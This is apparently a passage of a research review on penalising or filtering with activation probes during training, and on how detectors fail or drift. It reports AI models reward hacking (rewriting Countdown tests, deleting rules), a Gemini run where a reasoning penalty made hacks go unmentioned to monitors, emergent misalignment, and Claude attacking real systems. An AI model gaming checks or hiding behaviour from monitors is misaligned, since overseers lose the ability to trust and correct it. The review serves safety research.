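Prasad and colleagues did change the model's weights, aiming to make Gemma-3-12B state fewer falsehoods in long factual answers. Two probes locate claims in an answer and estimate which are false. The model is then prompted separately to keep, retract or correct each suspect claim. Two more probes score its revision, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring revisions more likely. All four probes were trained on labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used web search to check the facts.

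During training, the reward probes read the frozen original model's activations as it processed the revision, so the trained model could increase its reward only by changing what it wrote. The team also multiplied the probe's score by the original model's ratings of the text's legibility and relevance, which made it harder to earn reward with nonsense that happened to score well on the probe.

After 360 training steps, the complete system, using the best of 32 revisions, made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from more accurate ordinary answers. Another 35 came from inserting revisions into an answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 from the revisions themselves. Training therefore changed the model's default behaviour fairly little, which may be one reason its other abilities changed little.

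| Test | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 69.2% | 67.2% |
| GSM8K | 72.3% | 73.0% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 23.3% | 23.0% |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 26.3% | 27.3% |
| HellaSwag | 83.8% | 83.6% |

Scores on five further tests moved by at most 0.4 points. Prasad and colleagues describe performance as similar on all the tests, which is fair except for MMLU. If they used all 14,042 MMLU questions, the 2-point drop is more than three standard errors, and it is as large as the drop RMU caused in Yi-34B. The maths result is also weaker than it looks, because the test might have missed damage to long reasoning. Google reports 83.8% on MATH for the original model, so a set-up that gave it 23.3% probably left it little room to reason.

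Other checks showed little change. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it had not simply become more cautious. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, so the signal remained detectable. In rare cases, repeated or severe revisions inserted into an answer made the rest of it degenerate.

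The outcome was much better than in the failed Countdown runs, where the probe read a copy that the researchers kept updating. Freezing the copy can't explain all of the improvement, because those runs also had no second score to keep the text sensible. The model can still learn to exploit the probe's mistakes, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further training might cause this.

### Hiding a concept during training

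Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT; Casademunt et al., 2025) acts on the trained model's activations without penalising them. According to a summary in the LessWrong post *inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, it projects the directions that represent an unwanted concept out of the activations during fine-tuning. This is the projection from the earlier example of medicine and violence, h′ = h − (h·v)v, applied along several directions at right angles to each other. Later layers receive h′, so fine-tuning can't lower the task loss by making them rely on the concept at those points. The gradient that flows back to h also loses its component along those directions, so the task loss, unlike a penalty, doesn't directly train the model to strengthen, weaken or disguise the concept at that layer.

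In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested this operation on emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf found the directions by comparing the original model's activations on identical answers given after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice.

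| Intervention | Misaligned replies without it | Misaligned replies with it |
|---|---|---|
| Project the directions out during fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% |
| Project out as many random directions | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Project the directions out of the weight gradient instead | 26.7% | 26.6% |

The average coherence score rose from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100, so incoherent text does not explain the zero misalignment result. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model normally and applied the projection only while the model wrote its answers, misalignment fell by just 36%. The method therefore seems to work mainly by preventing the model from learning the behaviour.

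The projection also removed the behaviour that the training was supposed to teach. The model's score for giving the narrow bad advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000, well past the 5-point limit that Nadaf had set in advance. Losing bad advice is harmless, but losing a useful task would not be, and the experiment can't show whether that would happen. Nadaf calculated both the misalignment rate and the advice score from the same alignment ratings, so anything that raises those ratings everywhere lowers both. A model fine-tuned on harmless data kept a full score under the projection, but Nadaf doesn't treat that as independent evidence either.

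In a similar test, a direct penalty preserved more of the trained behaviour. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) picked 20 internal features of Llama-3.1-8B that could switch misalignment on and off, and penalised fine-tuning only when it moved them from their original values in the harmful direction. Averaged over six kinds of bad training data, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% and the trained behaviour by only 4%, while incoherent replies rose by 2.7 percentage points. On financial advice, a stronger penalty reduced misalignment from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of replies were incoherent.

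With longer training, the misalignment came back even at high λ. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found new features in the same layer that could produce it, and think the model had rerouted the behaviour through them. A projection also covers only the directions the developer chose, so it may have the same problem.

Removing a reading and pushing it below zero can have opposite effects on misalignment. Nadaf cites Drake and Eberstadt (2026), who steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the relevant direction during fine-tuning and saw misalignment rise from 24% to 51%. When they instead projected the direction out of two models of other sizes, they found less misalignment. They attribute the increase to the optimiser compensating for the negative reading that steering produced. They ran each version only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a strong penalty could push the reading below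 zero in the same way.

### Removing training examples

OLMo 2 7B, an open model, learned during preference training to answer some harmful requests when the user added a formatting instruction. When asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, it refused every time, but it complied 95% of the time when the user added "no more than 50 words". The version from just before preference training refused both requests. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) used activations to find the training pairs responsible.

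They collected 150 requests on which the two versions of the model behaved differently. For each request, they fed both replies to the earlier version and subtracted its average activation on the refusal from its average activation on the harmful reply. They averaged these differences to get a vector b for the bad habit. For each training pair, they then computed d, the activation for the preferred reply minus the activation for the rejected one, and ranked all 378,000 pairs by the cosine between b and d. A high cosine means that training the model to favour the preferred reply pushes it towards the habit. They then changed the data and repeated the preference training from the earlier version.

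| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful replies | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | No noticeable change on GSM8K or IFEval, slightly more over-refusal |
| Swap the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs | 78% | Small loss on GSM8K, slightly more over-refusal |
| Remove all pairs with replies from the four worst source models | 84% | No significant change on GSM8K |

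According to the study's main text, filtering did not worsen over-refusal, but the appendix reports a slight increase. An increase would be unsurprising given which pairs the ranking removes. One of the five highest-ranked pairs taught the model to write a poem mocking a public figure's looks, which is unkind but hardly dangerous. A pair that taught it to refuse a sarcastic critique of a children's TV show ranked near the bottom, so it stayed in the data. Removing the first kind of pair and keeping the second shifts the balance towards refusal.

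Once the probe existed, the ranking cost about $30 to compute, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having GPT-5-mini score every reply for toxicity. It also gave the largest reduction when used to remove 30,000 pairs, although the other two rankings did better with the smallest number of removals.

Filtering can help only if a limited set of examples causes the problem. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applied the approach to sycophancy and found no reduction even after removing 60,000 pairs. The paper concludes that sycophancy is spread throughout the data rather than concentrated in a small group of examples. However, it took each reply's activations from the version of the model that wrote it, while Xiao and Aranguri took both replies' activations from the earlier version. The resulting vector mixes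 differences between the replies with differences between the two models, which may have made the ranking worse.

### Learning the bad behaviour in weights that will be deleted

In reinforcement learning the model keeps producing new examples, so a developer can't clean the data beforehand. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use a monitor to decide which weights each attempt may change, without changing the reward. Their method, GRAFT, adds two equal groups of new neurons to every layer of a model and freezes the original weights. Both groups are active while the model attempts a task.

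If the monitor does not flag an attempt, both the "retain" and "forget" groups learn from it. If it does, only the forget group learns, with an update twice as large to make up for the group that doesn't. Without the doubling, flagged attempts would have less influence than unflagged ones, and the monitor would act as a weak penalty. After training, the developer deletes the forget group. To prepare the model for this, training includes some practice with only the retain group active, usually on problems where cheating is impossible.

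GRAFT's monitors read text, not activations. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B played a version of Countdown in which it returned both its equation and the program that tests the equation. It could cheat by returning a test that always passes, deleting the rule that each number be used exactly once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the always-passing tests. When the team used it as a reward penalty, the model stopped returning such tests but deleted the rule in about 26% of its attempts.

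With GRAFT, the finished model cheated 1.6% of the time, compared with 4.7% before the reinforcement learning. It solved 79.2% of the puzzles, up from 60.2%. That is a gain of 19 points, though the figure in the paper's main text is about 16. Updating both groups on every attempt and then deleting one produced a model that solved as many puzzles but still cheated about 22% of the time.

The tricks the monitor missed mattered less because the model had little to gain from using them. During training, always-passing tests earned full reward, and the model used them in up to 38% of attempts before the team deleted the forget group. A penalty takes away the reward for these tests, so the undetected tricks become the easiest way to earn full reward.

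The team also tested the Countdown models on two sets of ordinary programming problems. Most figures below are averages over three runs, but those for GRAFT are over eight.

| Training | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.5% | 28.7% |
| Countdown, no safeguard | 44.6% | 19.5% |
| Countdown, reward penalty | 70.7% | 25.5% |
| Countdown, GRAFT | 68.9% | 31.3% |
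| LeetCode practice only | 75.1% | 46.4% |

GRAFT did no visible harm to these related abilities, while training without a safeguard lowered both scores. The difference between GRAFT and the reward penalty is within the noise. In the last row, GRAFT gained far less on LeetCode problems, even though its practice problems also came from LeetCode. Some of the benefit may have been stored in the neurons that the team deleted. In four tests with differently worded prompts, deleting the forget group lowered performance by 3 to 7 points.

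The drawback was clearer in smaller models. In six simple tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, GRAFT prevented more cheating than any other method, but it often did worse on the intended task than a reward penalty. Without the practice in its final form, performance fell almost to zero on two of the six tasks. In another task, the model learned to cheat on every prompt, so there were no honest attempts to learn from and GRAFT could not teach the task.

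Ward and colleagues also adapted the method to training on written examples. They trained Qwen3-32B on transcripts of programming work, half of which contained cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating ones. When a prompt told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did. The untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data both cheated on about 30%. Ward and colleagues point out that never cheating when told to could itself be a side effect, because the model ignored an instruction. Without that prompt, most methods led to little cheating, and a version that didn't route the updates solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did. Each result comes from a single training run.

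### When the detector is wrong

All of these methods avoid the pressure a direct penalty puts on a model to disguise a concept in its activations. They differ in what happens when the detector misses something bad or flags something harmless.

| Method | After a miss | After a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Probe in the reward model | A sycophantic answer can win | A good answer loses reward |
| Reward probe on a frozen copy | Training reinforces a bad revision | Training discourages a good revision |
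| Projection during fine-tuning | The model learns the behaviour through other directions | The model trains without useful information |
| Filtering a fixed dataset | A bad example stays in | A useful example is lost |
| GRAFT | Both groups of neurons learn from a bad attempt | Only the neurons that will be deleted learn from a good attempt |

The bad examples a filter misses do the least harm when the training data are fixed, because their number can't grow during training. In reinforcement learning it can, because the model learns from its own attempts. When Ward and colleagues removed flagged attempts from training in their six simple tasks, the model still cheated, almost always in ways the monitor couldn't detect, just as it did under a penalty. The good result on OLMo's fixed preference data is therefore no reason to expect filtering to work in reinforcement learning.

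False alarms have been tested much less. The monitor in the Countdown experiment flagged one kind of cheating and nothing else, and every labelled transcript in the 32-billion-parameter experiment contained cheating. Activation probes are less precise. In use, Prasad and colleagues' probes for false claims missed about four in ten of them, and about one flag in seven was wrong. If a probe like that replaced GRAFT's text monitor, some honest attempts would train only the neurons that the developer later deletes, and the finished model would probably be worse at its task.

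## What the side effects mean for oversight through activations

Activation-based oversight includes both detecting misbehaviour and training the model to remove it, and nearly all the side effects come from the training. A probe that misses four in ten false claims can still help a person who checks its flags. Using the same probe in training is riskier because every flag affects how the model is updated, and nobody checks the flags first.

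### Detecting misbehaviour and training it away

Reading a probe doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't reduce the model's capabilities, and the probe's mistakes do limited harm. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a task and cheats in 100 of them. A probe catches 90 of the cheats and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,900 honest attempts, for a total of 288 flags. Fewer than a third of the flags are correct, but a reviewer can find 90% of the cheating by checking 288 attempts instead of 10,000.

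If the developer uses the same flags to reduce the reward, 198 of the 288 penalties (69%) fall on honest attempts, and the ten missed cheats keep their full reward. If training cuts detected cheating from 90 attempts to 9 and nothing else changes, that share rises to 96%. From then on, the penalty mostly discourages whatever the flagged honest attempts have in common. This means training targets the detector's errors, as it did when arithmetic collapsed in the Countdown runs.

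Cao and colleagues measured how large such errors can be on requests from sources not used to train their harmfulness probes. In the original chat models, a probe at the last token before the answer flagged 97% to 99% of harmful requests, but also 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look harmful. A probe at the last token of the request flagged only 1% to 6% of those harmless requests, but it also flagged only 27% to 51% of the harmful ones. If a developer penalised the model for answering requests the first probe flagged, the model would learn to refuse many harmless requests. With the second probe, the model could answer about half or more of the harmful requests without being penalised.

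A strong penalty can also cost capability, which gives developers a reason to weaken it. Libon and colleagues built this compromise into their choice of models, with a 95% floor on capability scores. The earlier approximation for small λ gives an idea of what a stricter limit would cost. Write G for gᵀH⁻¹g. The task loss rises by R = ½λ²G and the penalty falls by F = λG, so

F = √(2GR)

A developer who accepts only half the rise in task loss still gets 71% of the fall in the penalty. If the penalty tracks the behaviour, a cautious developer therefore gives up less than one might expect.

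Developers can respond only to damage they measure. They are therefore under less pressure to weaken a penalty when it does concentrated damage, such as RMU's damage to virology performance, than when it does mild damage across a well-known benchmark.

The detector may also become unreliable, because training can lower its score without removing the behaviour. This is harder to notice than lost knowledge, which the right test can reveal, because a failed detector gives the same low score that it would give a well-behaved model. The developer therefore needs other evidence that was not used in training.

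### Whether interpretability should stay out of training

Some safety researchers want to keep interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, out of training. They call training on internals "the most forbidden technique", and some criticised Goodfire for investing in it. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He is unsure whether such methods would do more good than harm in the most advanced models, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out.

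Nanda mainly argues that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for what the developer wants. The convention is that developers may apply that pressure to a model's behaviour but not to its written reasoning, and few have applied it to the model's internals. Nanda sees no reason in principle why internals should be a worse target than behaviour, but whether they are depends on facts nobody has yet established. Some goals may also be easier to specify using internals, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reason, and not only because it knows someone is watching. A reward based on the answer can't separate those cases if the answers are the same.

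The critics' best argument is that training against activations leaves less to check afterwards. Machine-learning researchers keep some data out of training as a test set, because a model can do well on examples it has trained on without having learned anything general. The critics want interpretability to serve as a similar independent check. As one commenter on Nanda's post put it, a developer who trains against bad behaviour can still look for its causes in the written reasoning, and beyond that in the activations. If the developer trains against the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have learned to represent it differently, and there is nothing further upstream to inspect. This is a good answer to the charge of a double standard, because training on behaviour leaves more independent evidence even though both targets are proxies.

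Nanda replied that interpretability includes many tools, which might not all fail together. Linear probes might fail while nonlinear ones still work, and a detector for one concept might fail while detectors for others are unaffected. The method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 could serve as a different kind of check. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. The method doesn't require choosing a concept or direction in advance, so a penalty on a probe would not target it directly. But it would still read the altered activations, and Nanda lists whether such tools would still work as an open question.

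The two sides also disagree about who has the burden of proof. The commenter expects laboratories to adopt any method that helps and to assume that it hides nothing until someone shows otherwise. The commenter cites written reasoning, which Anthropic originally trained against. Nanda thinks outsiders could easily run the necessary experiments, but would want evidence that the method fails at its purpose or that the detector it breaks was useful. This reply is only partly convincing, because outsiders can test a method on open models but can't repeat a laboratory's own training, and the effect on a detector may depend on the details of that training.

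### When the pressure on a detector is greatest

Nanda is more worried about probes that developers keep refitting during training than about frozen ones. A frozen probe puts pressure on one direction, and someone can probably fit a new probe afterwards. Refitting puts pressure on "the property of being probeable", and Nanda expects this to eventually destroy that property. But Nanda concedes that refitting probably also makes the penalty more effective.

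Another commenter objected that this doesn't follow. A model that has shifted its activations in a way that a new probe could track may well do so again, but that is no reason to expect a shift that no new probe can track. The evidence so far favours the commenter, since Libon and colleagues could still detect harmfulness with fresh probes after training against refitted ones. But their runs lasted at most 50 steps, and Nanda's claim is about much more pressure than that.

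The pressure also depends on whether the model has another good way to do its task. Nanda describes gradient descent as taking the path of least resistance. The intervention has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way to do well, but if the model could also do well by behaving as the developer wants, the intervention only has to be harder to defeat than the good behaviour is to learn. This fits the weak effect of Wehner and Fritz's penalty on a model that was also learning to predict toxic comments, and the better results with Qwen3-14B, which already had honest answers available.

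Nanda would worry less about training on internals for ordinary product improvements, such as code with fewer needless error-handling statements or replies better suited to a user's culture. Such training would be less likely to affect the signals an auditor needs. If that is right, safety applications put those signals at the most risk, because a penalty on deception acts on the concept an auditor wants to detect.

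### How hard such training is to build

Nanda doesn't expect laboratories to use internals in training their best models soon, partly because changing their highly optimised training systems would be "a massive pain". A commenter disagreed, arguing that in reinforcement learning a developer could run the model over each attempt, apply a probe and add its score to the reward. Nanda accepted that this would be only fairly annoying. The laboratory would have to read activations while the model writes, or run the finished text through the model again. Nanda still thought laboratories would resist the added complexity, because training is delicate and failures are expensive.

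The commenter estimated that the work would take a few days at most and was unlikely to break anything, since a probe needs very little memory or compute. Refitting the probe during training would not be much harder. The commenter seems to have the better case on the engineering. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty often already runs a frozen copy of the original model on each attempt to get its probabilities. A probe on that copy, like the ones Prasad and colleagues used, would add one dot product per token. Passing a gradient through a probe on the trained model's own activations requires more changes, but research teams routinely do this on smaller models.

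Reward models are in effect probes, since they typically calculate a score from their final activations with a linear formula. Developers have trained against them for years without obvious harm to interpretability. This shows that the engineering is feasible, so difficulty is unlikely to keep laboratories from training on internals if they expect large gains, and Nanda agrees that large gains could persuade them. But it is little evidence about the safety of activation penalties, because a reward model usually reads its own activations, not the chat model's, so training against it doesn't push the chat model to change how it represents the concept being scored.

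### How probes change without any penalty

A probe can stop working even if it is kept out of training. Cao and colleagues found this in November 2026 when they fine-tuned chat models on harmless data. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused to explain how to rob a bank. After 200 training steps on 1,600 everyday instructions, it began its answer with a plan for the robbery. When it was given the same amount of training on school maths instead, it still refused.

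They measured a probe's separation, which is the difference between its average scores on harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. The table gives the median share of the original separation that remained after fine-tuning. A model counts as having weaker refusals if the share of harmful requests it complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points after fine-tuning. This happened in 84 of the 138 fine-tuned models.

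| Probe | End of request, weaker refusals | Just before answer, weaker refusals | Just before answer, refusals kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refitted linear probe | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the end of the request, both the frozen and the refitted probe separated harmful and harmless requests as well as before. The activations there had still moved, and in the models with weaker refusals they had typically moved by about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages. A detector can therefore still work well after activations have moved a lot.

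In those models, the frozen probe lost 62% of its separation just before the answer. Refitting the probe recovered a little under half of the loss, so part of the change was a rearrangement that a new linear probe could detect. The rest was a real reduction in how far apart the two groups were.

The last row of the table is a control. A request's length has nothing to do with harm, yet a probe for length also lost much of its separation at this position, so some of the drift is a general effect of training a model on new answers. The drift can also happen quickly. Among the runs that the team tracked step by step, those that ended with weaker refusals had lost half the separation after 25 of the 200 steps.

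These figures give a baseline for judging activation penalties. To get a baseline for a particular model, a developer should train a second copy on the same data without the penalty, then compare frozen and refitted probes on both copies and at both positions. Only the additional loss of probe performance in the penalised copy is a side effect of the penalty.

Drift can even be useful as a sign that harmful compliance has increased. Across the 138 models, the frozen probe kept less separation just before the answer in models whose harmful compliance had risen more (a rank correlation of −0.87). Cao and colleagues suggest publishing this separation next to the refusal rate of every fine-tuned model. But they studied only supervised fine-tuning, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Probes may drift differently in reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own attempts.

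### A penalty on written reasoning

Google has published a case in which a penalty made a useful signal misleading, though the signal was text rather than activations. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

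During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty probably caused this rise, because the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before in a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning.

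If the 26% increase also applies to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while cheating increased by a quarter. Dragan and Popa cite the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

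None of these figures measures activations, so we can't assume the result applies to them. A model can leave a word out of its reasoning and still perform the same calculation, whereas an activation penalty acts on the calculation itself. The penalty could therefore be harder to satisfy without a real change in behaviour, if the task depends on the penalised activations. It could also be easier to satisfy, because a probe leaves most of a layer unconstrained. The Google run can't show which effect is larger.

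Google's researchers could see that the reasoning had become misleading because they could still recognise hacks from the finished solutions, which illustrates why an independent check matters.

### What laboratories say about their own practice

Anthropic has been giving more priority to reading activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from the long-term goal of fully understanding models towards work that can help with safety now or within about 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team wants to use activations to catch misbehaviour in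 both training and deployment.

Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including cases where Claude attacked real computer systems. Lindsey says these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Such uses weaken one of Nanda's arguments. Nanda had said that interpretability might not be worth protecting as a test set, partly because Anthropic's use of it looked experimental and no important decision seemed to depend on it. But the decline of written reasoning also strengthens Nanda's other argument, because developers will find more behaviour that they can't specify from the text alone.

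Goodfire, which also develops methods for training on internals, has built probes for reward hacking that developers can use without penalising activations. Its paper *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents. The definition of hacking appears broad, since Goodfire's examples include models reasoning about hidden tests or copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem themselves.

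The researchers found a direction for hacking by taking the difference of means on simple, artificial coding examples. To check what it represented, they looked for internet texts that activated it strongly. One described manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use, and another an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information in its pictures. Probes for the signal caught some hacks that a language model missed when reading the written reasoning. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so an independent test of the probes would be valuable.

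Goodfire proposes using the flags to pause an agent in the middle of a hack, or to find broken and impossible tasks and repair them before training continues. At such high rates of hacking, pausing every flagged attempt would interrupt at least half of all attempts, so repairing tasks looks more practical. Repairing a task removes the reward for cheating without penalising the activations that reveal it, and a false alarm mostly wastes an engineer's time. Some selection still remains, because faulty tasks stay in training if the probe misses the hacks they encourage. The model could therefore get practice in the kinds of cheating that the probe detects worst.

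These accounts describe monitoring, auditing and repair. They do not rule out that some laboratory also penalises activations when it trains production models, or that such a penalty has damaged one.

Even if a laboratory trained on its own probes, outside assessors could preserve an untouched test by keeping detectors that the laboratory never sees. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangement includes rules on conflicts of interest, which matter for Goodfire because it and OpenAI have discussed a possible acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. An acquisition would give OpenAI access to Goodfire's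 detectors.
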